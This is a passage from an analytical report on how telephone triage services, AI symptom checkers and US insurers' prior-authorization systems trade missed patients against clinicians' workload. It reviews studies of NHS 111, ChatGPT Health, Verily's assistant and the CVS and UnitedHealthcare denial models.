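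Which clinician took the call mattered more than almost anything about the patient. In the 2023 analysis, the middle half of clinicians chose an urgent outcome for between 38% and 70% of their calls, although all of them used the same software. In the 2025 analysis, the odds of possible under-triage, judged by later hospital admission, were about 16 times higher for clinicians near the top of the range than for those near the bottom. The odds were 5.6 times higher at one provider than at another with a similar mix of staff. They were also about 70% higher for calls between midnight and 6 am than for afternoon calls, and 66% higher for calls shorter than five minutes than for those lasting 10 to 15.

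Sexton and colleagues suggest that clinicians may skip some of the software's questions in very short calls. This could be due to time pressure or the habits of particular clinicians. Either way, a provider that sets one threshold in its software may in practice be applying dozens of different ones.

### Callers with suspected COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, the NHS asked people with suspected COVID-19 to contact NHS 111 instead of going to a hospital or a GP. The stated purpose was to protect hospitals from patients who didn't need treatment, so this is an unusually clear case of a system deployed to reduce load. Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues followed 40,261 adults who called the Yorkshire service between March and June (*Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, 2022). Unlike the samples above, theirs included people whose call ended with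 self-care advice.

Within 30 days of first calling, 1,200 of these people (3%) had died or needed organ support, such as a ventilator. NHS 111 had referred 890 of them for an ambulance or an urgent assessment, a sensitivity of 74.2%. The other 310 were among the 24,335 callers who got self-care advice or a non-urgent assessment.

Those 310 people were 26% of the callers who became gravely ill but 1.3% of all callers given non-urgent advice, so the negative predictive value was 98.7%. As in the invented example, serious cases were so rare that giving every caller non-urgent advice would have produced a negative predictive value of 97%.

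Triage did separate high-risk callers from low-risk ones. The risk was about 11% among callers who got an ambulance and 0.7% among those advised to care for themselves. The 310 "missed" cases had also received different kinds of advice. Only 85 were advised to care for themselves, while most of the others were waiting for a further COVID-19 assessment that the service considered non-urgent, so the default outcome for them was a delay.

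Some of the 310 may not have needed urgent care when they called. Nearly half of all the deaths and organ support came more than a week after the first call. A caller with a mild fever can be triaged correctly and still be in intensive care ten days later. Sensitivity was higher, at 81.4%, for people who became gravely ill within three days.

Other misses look more like errors in estimating risk, which changing the threshold wouldn't have fixed. Among people who later became gravely ill, those with diabetes had 66% higher odds of having received non-urgent advice. Callers with chronic respiratory disease were more likely to get an urgent response they turned out not to need. Marincowitz and colleagues point out that early guidelines, based on influenza, emphasised respiratory disease and may have underestimated the danger of diabetes.

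The service also gave too little weight to repeat calls. Among people who became gravely ill, those who contacted NHS 111 three or more times had four times the odds of having been missed, compared with those who called once. A third call about the same illness is a useful warning sign that is easy to check. The researchers passed the finding on to the service.

Marincowitz and colleagues estimate that without telephone triage, the region might have needed about 61 more ambulances or urgent assessments a day per million people. That is a large number for a service under such strain, so the need to keep hospitals open could justify a high threshold in March, despite the misses.

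The threshold seems to have fallen once the strain eased. From 2 June, sensitivity rose from 73.2% to 85.7%, and specificity fell from 62.7% to 51.5%. By then, new callers with suspected COVID-19 had dropped from about 475 a day to about 150. A service should lower its threshold as its experts become less scarce, but this change may have had nothing to do with capacity. NHS 111 switched to new versions of the software the same day, which added loss of taste or smell as a symptom. The later sensitivity figure is also based on only 98 callers who became gravely ill.

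### When nurses overrule the software

In telephone triage in the Netherlands, a nurse picks the caller's main complaint and enters the answers to a few questions into a program called the Netherlands Triage Standard. The program then suggests an urgency level, which the nurse can overrule, often after consulting a GP.

Chest discomfort is a hard test for this arrangement, because most callers with it have nothing dangerous and a few are having a heart attack. Dutch researchers compared the urgency levels given to 2,023 such callers from 2014 to 2016 with their eventual diagnoses. About 14% had a heart attack, unstable angina or another life-threatening condition. The software gave 27% of these patients too low an urgency, one that didn't require them to be seen within an hour. After nurses overruled the software where they saw fit, the share of these patients with too low an urgency fell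 to 14%.

Nurses changed the urgency in only 13% of calls, and raised it in most of those. Their changes halved the number of seriously ill patients given too low an urgency, but also reduced specificity from 43% to 34%, so more people without a dangerous condition got an urgent response. Of the 41 seriously ill patients whose urgency was still too low, 36 were at the next level down, which usually means seeing a GP within a few hours.

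Here the clinicians moved patients to a higher level of urgency, whereas in England they mostly moved them to a lower one. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because chest pain was also the symptom English clinicians were most likely to upgrade. Scripted triage can be too cautious about earache and not cautious enough about chest pain. A clinician who corrects both errors will seem to favour upgrading or downgrading depending on which callers the researchers choose.

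Better questions might reduce both over-referral and under-referral. *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* notes that experts wrote the Dutch chest-pain protocol by consensus and that nobody validated it before it was introduced. The paper tested two short clinical scores on calls about chest pain and found that either would produce fewer unnecessary referrals than the current protocol while missing a similar number of serious cases. A service using such a score could reduce its experts' load without increasing under-referral, or keep the load the same and use the freed appointments to catch more heart attacks.

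In Denmark's Copenhagen region, callers to the out-of-hours helpline reach either a nurse, who must use decision software, or a physician, who may use it. In the Central Denmark Region, callers reach a GP without such software. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) compares triage by these three groups, using a panel of 24 physicians who assessed 1,294 recorded calls from late 2016.

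| | Under-triage | Over-triage | Average call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurses with software | 3.7% | 9.1% | 4 min 44 s |
| GPs | 7.3% | 4.3% | 2 min 57 s |
| Physicians from various specialties | 6.1% | 8.2% | 4 min 1 s |

Nurses under-triaged about half as often as GPs and over-triaged about twice as often. As with English call handlers and clinicians, the less highly trained group was more cautious. Graversen and colleagues also cite two large randomised trials comparing nurses with GPs, and neither found that nurse triage led to more deaths, hospital admissions or emergency visits.

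The software may have helped the nurses, who also did better at identifying the caller's problem and asking the essential questions, but it wasn't the only difference between the two groups. The nurses had a six-week introductory course, regular audits and longer calls. They were paid by the hour, while the GPs earned a fee for each service. The GPs' referrals made work, though paid work, for their colleagues, because their own cooperative ran the clinics and home visits. The Copenhagen nurses' referrals made work for hospital emergency departments, which ran the clinics for the helpline.

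The Copenhagen physicians had the same employer and hourly pay as the nurses and over-triaged almost as often, but their under-triage rate was closer to that of the GPs. So the organisation might explain some of the over-triage, and the nurses' training or compulsory software might explain some of their low under-triage. The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because the nurses under-triaged only 16 calls (3.7%), and a single assessor rated each call.

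### Ordinary calls and simulated emergencies

Estimates of the safety of telephone triage vary widely with the type of call studied. A systematic review, *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (2011), pooled studies and found that triage was safe, meaning that it didn't underestimate the patient's need, in 97% of ordinary calls and 89% of real calls from highly urgent patients. When researchers or actors called pretending to have a serious illness, it was safe in only 46% of calls.

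Much of the gap between 97% and 46% again comes from the denominator, because every simulated caller needed urgent care and most ordinary callers didn't. If one call in 18 were urgent and triage got 54% of those wrong, 97% of all calls would still be triaged safely.

That doesn't explain why triage did so much worse with simulated emergencies than with real ones. The review suggests this is partly because researchers identify mistakes differently in the two kinds of study. They write each simulated case with a right answer, and any other decision counts as an error. For a real call, an expert usually judges the decision afterwards, when several decisions may seem defensible and the patient may have turned out to be less ill than they sounded. The studies also differed in setting, with six of the ten simulations testing emergency departments and urgent care centres. Results for individual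 studies ranged from 9% to 100%.

Studies of simulated calls measure errors more objectively, but they cover few kinds of illness and can't show how often a real patient would have called back or gone to hospital anyway. Studies of real calls show what happens in practice, but they may miss errors that nobody followed up.

Simulation also gives the strongest evidence that first-line triage can be too lax. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, a Dutch study from 2008, people posing as patients called 17 out-of-hours centres without being detected. Triage staff underestimated the urgency in 41% of calls and overestimated it in 1%. On average, they asked only 21% of the questions that the agreed standard required. The cases were of moderate and low urgency, so the errors were less dangerous than missing a heart attack.

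Other results are more balanced. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* describes a Belgian study in which physicians thought that telephone operators had underestimated the urgency of 12% of calls and overestimated it for 17%. It also cites a Dutch study in which nurses judged the urgency correctly for 69% of patients and underestimated it for 19%, so they overestimated it for at most 12%.

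Scripted triage is therefore cautious when the script is cautious and staff follow it. NHS Pathways appears to work this way for most symptoms. Patients and carers interviewed by Sexton and colleagues described the first call as rigid, with little room for answers other than yes or no. That rigidity annoys callers and leads to many unnecessary referrals, but it also stops a hurried call handler from skipping four questions out of five.

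### Whether the goal is responsible

Some telephone services exist specifically to keep people away from an ambulance or a hospital, so they may offer a more direct test of under-referral. In England, nurses and paramedics in ambulance services now handle many low-urgency emergency calls by giving advice over the phone. *Safety, Appropriateness and Acceptability of Ambulance Telephone Advice* (Coster, 2022) followed 2,521 such patients in the East Midlands for three days. Sixty per cent did not visit an emergency department, enter hospital or die. Depending on the assumptions, between 2.5% and 10.5% entered hospital and between 0.06% and 0.24% died. Staff considered the service mostly safe but had concerns about under-triage and long waits for a clinician to call back. Because some patients were advised to go to an emergency department, a later admission doesn't necessarily mean the advice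 was wrong.

*Regional Virtual Acute Care Helpline in Singapore* (2026) reports that 69.1% of calls to a hospital group's helpline led to no emergency department visit within 72 hours, which it treats as a success. It describes under-triage as low, at 4.9% (110 of 2,232 callers). Over-triage was 39.6% (157 of the 397 callers whom the helpline sent to an emergency department). Another 148 of those 397 went and needed a hospital bed.

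The 110 appear to be callers who needed a hospital bed but whom the helpline hadn't sent to an emergency department. If so, the helpline identified only 148 of the 258 callers who ended up in hospital, a sensitivity of 57%. None of the callers entered intensive care within 72 hours, so the misses may not have been very serious. Still, a helpline that counts avoided visits as successes should publish the 57% sensitivity alongside the 4.9%.

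Even this doesn't show that the goal of avoiding visits caused the misses. A helpline with no such goal might have done just as badly with the same callers, because it is hard to tell over the phone who will need to be admitted to hospital.

The English comparison has similar problems. Clinicians have more training than call handlers, use different software, and speak only to callers who have already passed the first step, by which time there has been longer for symptoms to appear. They may also work for the urgent care provider that would have to see the patient, whereas call handlers pass the patient to somebody else. Any of these differences could explain why clinicians refer fewer people. Many of the calls also came during the pandemic, when the government was asking the public to protect the NHS.

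The evidence that load can affect individual decisions is clearer. According to *Performance of the Dutch Triage standard in managing fever in children* (2026), Dutch nurses may overrule the software's urgency level for logistical reasons, such as a busy schedule at the care centre. This could be sensible rationing. But if the record contains the lower urgency without the reason for it, software trained on it could learn the effects of a busy night, as it could from the critical care admissions.

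The most promising lead is the fivefold difference in the odds of under-triage between two English providers. Both used the same software and similar staff, and the analysis adjusted for symptoms, age, deprivation and time of day. One provider may have had a stricter target for appointments, or a few clinicians with unusual habits and little supervision. To find out whether the target mattered, someone would have to change it at one provider while keeping the staff, software and mix of callers the same.

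## Testing AI symptom tools for missed emergencies

A researcher can give an AI symptom tool the same written case many times, changing one detail each time, whereas nobody can rerun a real phone call with a different nurse. But as with simulated phone calls, the measured error rate depends heavily on how the researchers write the cases and decide which answers count as correct.

### ChatGPT Health and the 52%

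OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it for their paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They used 30 scenarios, each with one version that gave only symptoms and history and another that added test results and examination findings, for a total of 60 written cases. They then made 16 versions of each case, varying the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether something made care hard to reach. For each of the 960 prompts, the tool had to choose one of four answers: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency room now.

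Half the cases had a single right answer, and the other half had two acceptable ones. Among the single-answer cases, the tool under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of cases that needed only monitoring at home.

The 51.6% figure is 33 of 64 responses, all from two scenarios. One is a worsening asthma attack, and the other is diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones.

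| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

Together, the three rows give an under-triage rate of 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% estimates how often the tool misses emergencies in general, because both figures would change with a different mix of subtle and obvious cases. One reviewer wrote, in the peer review file that Ramaswamy and colleagues published, that the 16 variations hardly affected the advice, so the tool hadn't really faced 960 separate tests.

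In one version of the asthma case that the tool missed, the patient had low blood oxygen and had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, noting in its explanation that the patient could still speak in full sentences. It missed ketoacidosis five times when it had blood results, and never when it had only the symptoms. Some of the blood results were normal, and the tool called those reassuring.

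A tool whose only fault was a high referral threshold would miss many emergencies but raise few false alarms. ChatGPT Health did badly on both. When home-care cases came without test results, as most users' questions would, it sent 95% of them to a doctor. Over all the cases with a single right answer, it over-triaged 119 responses and under-triaged 43. Ramaswamy and colleagues think that it tends towards the middle of the scale, perhaps because its training data contained few cases at either extreme. (Errors at the ends of a scale can only go inwards, but that doesn't explain why it made so many more of them there.)

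According to the study's abstract, the advice shifted when family or friends played symptoms down, mostly towards less urgent care. This effect appeared only in borderline cases, where the share of responses that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 40 shifts in total, however, only 21 were towards less urgent care. In clear-cut urgent cases, under-triage was slightly less common when someone had played the symptoms down, though that could be chance. Such remarks can evidently change the tool's advice in borderline cases, but the study doesn't show that they reliably make it less urgent.

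ChatGPT Health can also refer users to a suicide crisis line by showing a banner with a link. The researchers ran 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts 16 times each, and in ten of them the banner never appeared. In one scenario, it appeared every time when the case included no laboratory results, but never after the researchers added normal results. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement from the team's institution, quotes one of the researchers calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The alerts were clearly erratic, which is a problem in itself, but the counts only weakly support the claim that they were inverted. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had thought of a method and in 23 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method.

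The tool's stated confidence wouldn't have helped a service decide which cases a nurse should check for such errors, since for any given case it was no higher when the answer was right. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots similarly gave a high confidence rating to 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 that under-triaged an emergency.

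### OpenAI's reply and a repeat of the test

OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect how people use the product. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said the tool is built for conversations in which it asks follow-up questions, not for giving a verdict on a single message. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that OpenAI also says ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Two of the journal's reviewers also objected that real patients don't write like the test cases, that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance, and that a tool forced to pick a letter may behave differently from one that can answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues answered that tidy, complete information is the best case, so the tool is unlikely to perform better with real users.

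Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested part of this dispute. They gave the same 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six general-purpose models from early 2026, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. They changed the wording of the cases and the form of the answer separately, with these results for the four emergency cases:

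| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original form, with a letter | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 20.8% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50.0% |

Most of the answers behind the 50% were sensible, although the figure looks like a confirmation of the original result. The typical answer to the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis was to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The graders had to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so many of these answers counted as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". No free-text answer recommended anything less urgent than that.

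The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the same researchers found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in none of the 25 answers where it had to choose a letter.

A doctor who reviewed some of the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't agree that the asthma case was an emergency, though three doctors working from clinical guidelines had judged that it was. The objection is strongest for the version without test results, which accounts for 15 of the original 33 misses. In that version, the six models also mostly advised seeing a doctor within two days. In the version with test results, the six models chose the emergency room every time when given the original prompt, whereas ChatGPT Health missed 13 of 16. Those 13 misses and the five missed cases of ketoacidosis look like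 real errors.

OpenAI's point about conversation has some support, because 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital depend on something the patient still had to check or report. But neither study let the patient reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a test with scripted replies the most important missing experiment in this field. Until someone runs it, we don't know how often a second message would correct the advice, or how many patients would stop reading after the first.

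Whatever the true error rate is, ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies are mistakes, not the result of a goal to save experts' time. Nobody commissioned the tool to reduce demand for doctors, and OpenAI doesn't pay for the appointments the tool recommends.

### Verily's three limits

Verily Health, an American health technology company, set a separate limit for each kind of error before it tested its symptom assistant. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by company employees, describes the test. A language model played the patient in 772 invented cases, and the assistant questioned it and then recommended immediate care, a non-urgent appointment or self-care. Up to five doctors judged each case without seeing the assistant's advice. Their most common judgment counted as the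 right answer, and ties generally went to the more urgent one.

The assistant passed only if the top of the 95% confidence interval for its error rate was below the limit, so that it was unlikely to pass by luck.

| Error | Limit | Result | 95% interval | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent case given less urgent advice | 5% | 6.9% (28 of 406) | 4.6% to 9.8% | No |
| Non-urgent case told to use self-care | 15% | 18.4% (56 of 305) | 14.2% to 23.2% | No |
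| Less serious case given too urgent advice | 30% | 11.0% (40 of 364) | 8.0% to 14.7% | Yes |

A single accuracy figure would have hidden this, since the assistant was right in 84% of cases. Because the company had set the limits in advance, it also couldn't easily decide afterwards that 6.9% was good enough. The limits are judgment calls, as there is no agreed standard for remote advice to adults. The company based the 5% partly on the American College of Surgeons' guidance on trauma.

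Under the company's own limits, the assistant could have over-triaged about 90 cases and missed up to 11 urgent ones and still passed. It over-triaged only 40 but missed 28 urgent cases, so its threshold for recommending immediate care seems to have been too high by those limits. It could have raised up to 50 more false alarms to find the 17 additional urgent cases it needed to pass.

That trade works only if the missed patients were just below the threshold, and there is some evidence that they were. The assistant missed three of the 312 urgent cases on which all the doctors agreed and 25 of the 94 cases on which they disagreed, which suggests that most of the misses were close calls. A lower threshold would probably catch many of them, but Verily would need to confirm this on new cases. If the language model has no numerical threshold to lower, the company could change its instructions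 instead. Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed some models' accuracy by several points that way.

The unused room under the over-triage limit is also partly due to the mix of cases in the test set. The assistant over-triaged 39% of self-care cases but only 5.6% of non-urgent ones, and the set had just 59 self-care cases against 305 non-urgent ones. If three-quarters of these less serious cases had been self-care, as might easily happen in real use, the same error rates would have put over-triage at about 31%, above the limit. On this set, an assistant that never recommended self-care would have passed both the non-urgent limit, with 0%, and the over-triage limit, with 21%. Anyone setting limits like these should either set one for each level of need or first weight the cases to match the expected users.

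Patwardhan and colleagues say the possible benefits of such a tool include less unnecessary use of care and better recognition of urgent conditions. The study doesn't show whether the aim of reducing unnecessary care influenced the threshold. They conclude that the assistant needs more work, and a trial with real users, before broader clinical use.

### What real users do with the advice

Verily's simulated patient answered whatever the assistant asked, and the assistant started with a detailed medical history. Members of the public give an assistant less information. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either one of three language models or any other source they liked. Most of those who could choose their source used a search engine or a health website. Each person read up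 to two of ten medical scenarios, imagined being the patient, and chose one of five options ranging from self-care to an ambulance.

Given the scenarios directly, the models chose the right option 56.3% of the time on average and named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models chose the right option in fewer than 44.2% of cases and named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the right option and worse at naming relevant conditions.

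Some of the loss occurred because users gave the models incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out relevant information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Users also often left relevant conditions out of their final answers, although the models mentioned at least one in about two-thirds of conversations or more. The models' advice also varied. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

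People in every group, including the control group, tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. An AI tool that misses some emergencies might therefore still improve on what people do without it, or it might reassure someone who would otherwise have gone to hospital. A test on written cases can't show which of these happens, because no patient decides what to do next.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the users. The simulated users chose the right option 57.3% of the time, far more often than the real users did, and their scores on each scenario only weakly predicted real users' scores. Verily's 6.9% may therefore be optimistic, although Verily used a different simulator and an assistant designed to ask questions. The models in the experiment date from 2024, and current ones are much better at answering medical questions. Whether that helps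 depends on how well they draw out what the user hasn't mentioned, which a better exam score doesn't establish.

### Patchs in English general practice

Patchs, an online system for sending requests to a GP practice, is closer to a tool deployed to reduce workload. NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Patient Automated Triage and Clinical Hub Scheduling system (PATCHS)* describes its purpose as helping to manage patient workload. In *GP Triage*, OneAdvanced, the company that sells Patchs, advertises a 43% reduction in triage workload. Patchs has an optional AI that labels each request as routine, urgent or emergency, and may show the patient a message pointing to another service. Staff can overrule the AI, as in the NHS App pilot. By early 2024, about 1,000 practices used Patchs, and about 200 of them had the AI switched on.

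The University of Manchester's *Evaluating the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Online Consultations* (2024) describes a plan to compare at least 20 practices that switch the AI on with at least 20 that don't, over the year before and the year after the switch. The main measure is the share of urgent and emergency requests that the practice completes late (after 48 hours for urgent requests and 24 hours for emergencies). Workload is a secondary measure. Putting late responses ahead of workload is a better choice of priorities than focusing on phone queues and satisfaction, as the NHS App pilot's published figures do.

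But the plan's main measure would miss under-referrals that staff don't correct. A request counts as urgent only if staff label it urgent or leave the AI's urgent label in place. If the AI labels an urgent request "routine" and nobody changes it, the request counts as a correct routine prediction and drops out of the measure. Suppose a practice gets 100 urgent requests and completes 25 late. If the AI labels ten of those 25 as routine and staff don't change the labels, the records will show 15 late requests out of 90. The delay rate will appear to have fallen from 25% to 17%, although no patient got help sooner.

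The plan also assumes that patients who cancel after seeing a message about another service went there without delay. The researchers acknowledge this assumption and will repeat the analysis without those patients. They will also count emergency department visits and emergency admissions among people who sent requests, which is the most likely way to find hidden misses.

A second project, the University of Manchester's *Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care*, aims to build better models from the records of about 227,000 patients. It will test whether AI can replicate clinicians' triage decisions, so a model could also learn whatever effect past shortages had on those decisions. In one stage, the new models will run in the background at practices where staff can't see the models' labels. Staff may still make mistakes, but this design is useful because the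 models can't influence their decisions and every disagreement will identify a request worth checking.

Neither project appears to have published results on delays or missed cases yet. In related work, researchers from Manchester and Cambridge asked patients and staff about AI in online consultations. *Patients happy with AI when used alongside human expertise* (Addelman, 2025) reports that patients and staff broadly welcomed it as long as it complemented doctors' expertise.

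## What insurers' prior-authorization systems show

Internal documents from American health insurers show part of how they weighed missed patients against the cost of care. Records from telephone triage services rarely show this, though they can show how many sick patients a service missed. For *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reviewed more than 280,000 pages of the insurers' documents.

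The documents came from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. All three sell Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. The insurer must cover whatever traditional Medicare would, but the government pays it a fixed sum for each member, so it saves money whenever it refuses to cover a treatment. In 2022, Medicare Advantage insurers received more than 46 million requests for prior authorization and denied about 7.4% of them in full or in part.

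### Two referrals in one request

A prior-authorization system makes two kinds of referral. It sends some requests to a nurse or physician who reviews them for the insurer. It also refers patients to treatment by approving requests. It can make too few referrals of one kind even if it makes plenty of the other.

| What happens to the request | Reviewer's time | Who loses if the decision is wrong |
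| --- | --- | --- |
| Software approves it | Saved | The insurer, which pays for unnecessary care |
| A reviewer reads the file and decides | Used | The insurer or the patient, depending on the mistake |
| A reviewer signs a denial in seconds | Mostly saved | The patient, who goes without care or pays for it |

The three insurers say that their software can only approve requests, and that a physician must make any final denial on medical grounds, as some US states now require. If so, trying to save reviewers' time should help patients, because the software can only save time by approving more requests. The cost of the treatments limits how many requests insurers are willing to let it approve.

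### What CVS counted as a mistake

In November 2019, a CVS team presented a model that predicted whether the company's staff would approve a request for an inpatient stay. The team had trained it on requests from 2017 and most of 2018, and then tested it on those from the following seven months. The model could approve a request by itself or leave it for a person. CVS tried two settings, with these results for Medicare Advantage members:

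| | "Maximize savings" | "Maximize auto-approvals" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Mistake" rate | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Net result for CVS | Gain of about $3.6 million | Loss of more than $400,000 |

A "mistake" was an automatic approval that CVS staff thought should have been a denial. Across nearly half a million requests, the difference of 0.6 percentage points is about 3,000 extra mistakes. CVS estimated that these cost more than $8 million, or roughly $2,700 each. The second setting's net result was only about $4 million worse, so it must also have saved about $4 million more in reviewers' time.

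This is the earlier threshold calculation with the insurer's costs in it. Sending a request to a reviewer costs c. If the reviewer would have refused the treatment, not sending the request costs the insurer L, the price of that treatment. The calculation leaves out the patient's loss from a wrong denial. Neither setting counted wrong denials as mistakes, and because the model learned from past decisions by CVS staff, it would have treated any wrong denials among them as correct.

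CVS's later figures show how low an insurer's threshold for human review can be. In October 2022, CVS estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 inpatient requests would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each. It also estimated that 225,000 denials had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,100 each. An insurer that considered only its own finances would therefore have a person review any request with more than about a 0.7% chance of denial ($76 divided by $11,100). Both figures are averages over very different requests, and the saving per denial excludes any other care CVS paid for when it denied a request. But even if the true saving per denial were a quarter as large, the threshold would be below 3%.

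The same arithmetic explains why insurers look closely at post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation some patients need after leaving hospital. In 2022, traditional Medicare paid about $14,650 for an average stay in a skilled nursing facility and about $1,907 for 30 days of nursing visits at home. In CVS's tests, the "mistake" rate was 5.2% for post-acute admissions and 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions. A CVS presentation then suggested automatically approving only 2.0% of post-acute requests, compared with 12.2% of Medicare Advantage inpatient requests overall.

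CVS told the subcommittee it did not use these models to decide on admissions between 2019 and 2022. It introduced one in May 2023, for skilled nursing facilities only, and says it kept trying to approve more cases automatically. The documents therefore show how the company valued errors, not that the model harmed anyone. But the company applied similar reasoning to its human reviewers. In March 2022, it set aside a plan to require prior authorization less often because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

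CVS also wanted fewer requests to reach its physicians. In January 2022, a senior employee listed the "MD referral rate", the share of requests forwarded to doctors, among the year's goals. The employee's boss replied that the aim was to cut "unnecessary" referrals. The subcommittee's staff thought that the reply also tied the success of the process to how often doctors denied the requests they received, and that this could pressure doctors to deny more.

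A rising denial rate doesn't always mean that more patients are being turned down. Suppose nurses forward 1,000 requests to doctors, who deny 300. If the nurses learn to approve 400 of the requests that the doctors would have approved, the doctors receive 600 and still deny 300. Their workload falls by 40% and their denial rate rises from 30% to 50%, but every patient gets the same decision. The doctors could also reach 50% by denying 500 of the original 1,000, which would turn down 200 more patients. To tell which has happened, a manager has to look at the number of denials and reread some of the files.

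### Why denials rose at UnitedHealthcare

UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its overall denial rate rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, because post-acute requests are a small part of the total. Insurers had to publish only the overall rate, so nobody outside the company could have seen the change.

While the rate was rising, a committee at the company was considering new software. One model, presented in March 2021, sorted requests into those it could approve and those that needed review by a person. It took into account how often the company already denied the service, how prone the service was to fraud or waste, and how much money an automatic approval would save in staff time. According to minutes from April, early tests had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", which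 means more denials. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later.

Clinicians still issued the denials, but they denied more requests when using the model than before. The company said they were finding evidence against the requests that the first review had missed. That is plausible, since a reviewer with a long file and little time will miss things. But the first review will also have missed some evidence in patients' favour, and software that mainly helps reviewers find reasons for denial would raise the denial rate even if the original decisions were right on average. The company could have checked its explanation by having physicians judge the files on which the two reviews disagreed, without telling them which decision came from which review.

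At the same April meeting, the committee heard about a second tool, which points reviewers to the important parts of a patient's record. In tests it cut six to ten minutes from each review. This needn't make the decisions worse if reviewers would otherwise have spent that time looking for the right page.

The test of the first model is better evidence of an effect than the timing of the rise in denials, because the rise has several possible causes. Post-acute denials were already increasing in 2020, before the committee saw either tool. In 2021, UnitedHealthcare also began moving its post-acute cases to naviHealth, which its parent company had bought the year before. And from March 2020, Medicare relaxed some admission rules so that overcrowded hospitals could move patients out, which may have changed who applied for a place.

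The other two insurers also don't show a simple link between automation and denials. CVS was developing several automated tools, but its denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable. It put 57.5% more post-acute requests through prior authorization, while its membership grew by about 40%. At Humana, denials of stays in long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive type of post-acute care, rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. The subcommittee's staff found no evidence that software caused the increase. They pointed instead to training sessions in which Humana stressed the high cost of these hospitals to its reviewers and gave them ways of explaining denials.

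An insurer can evidently raise its denial rate without AI. The documents are good evidence that all three companies were looking for savings in post-acute care, but much weaker evidence that software caused most of the extra denials.

### nH Predict and Cigna's bulk denials

naviHealth's best-known product is an algorithm called nH Predict, which estimates how much care a patient will need after hospital by comparing them with similar past patients. For one patient, who entered a nursing facility in June 2019, it projected a stay of 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day.

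If 16.6 days is about the middle of the range for similar patients, roughly half need to stay longer. The estimate could still be good for planning how many beds a facility needs. But an insurer that treated it as a limit would end coverage too early for about half of them, unless someone checked each patient's actual recovery first.

Accounts differ on how free staff were to depart from the estimate. The subcommittee's staff cite reporting by STAT, a health news outlet, that UnitedHealthcare set performance goals requiring reviewers to follow the algorithm's recommendations strictly. They also found a company presentation from January 2022 in which a care coordinator uses nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare replied that the algorithm did not make facility admission decisions, and that the presentation was wrong if it suggested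 otherwise.

In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealthcare's parent company over the nH Predict algorithm. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The families argue that the plan documents promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians. The ruling did not decide whether the algorithm had caused wrongful denials. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, list class actions among the consequences insurers have faced as reports of blanket, AI-assisted denials have increased.

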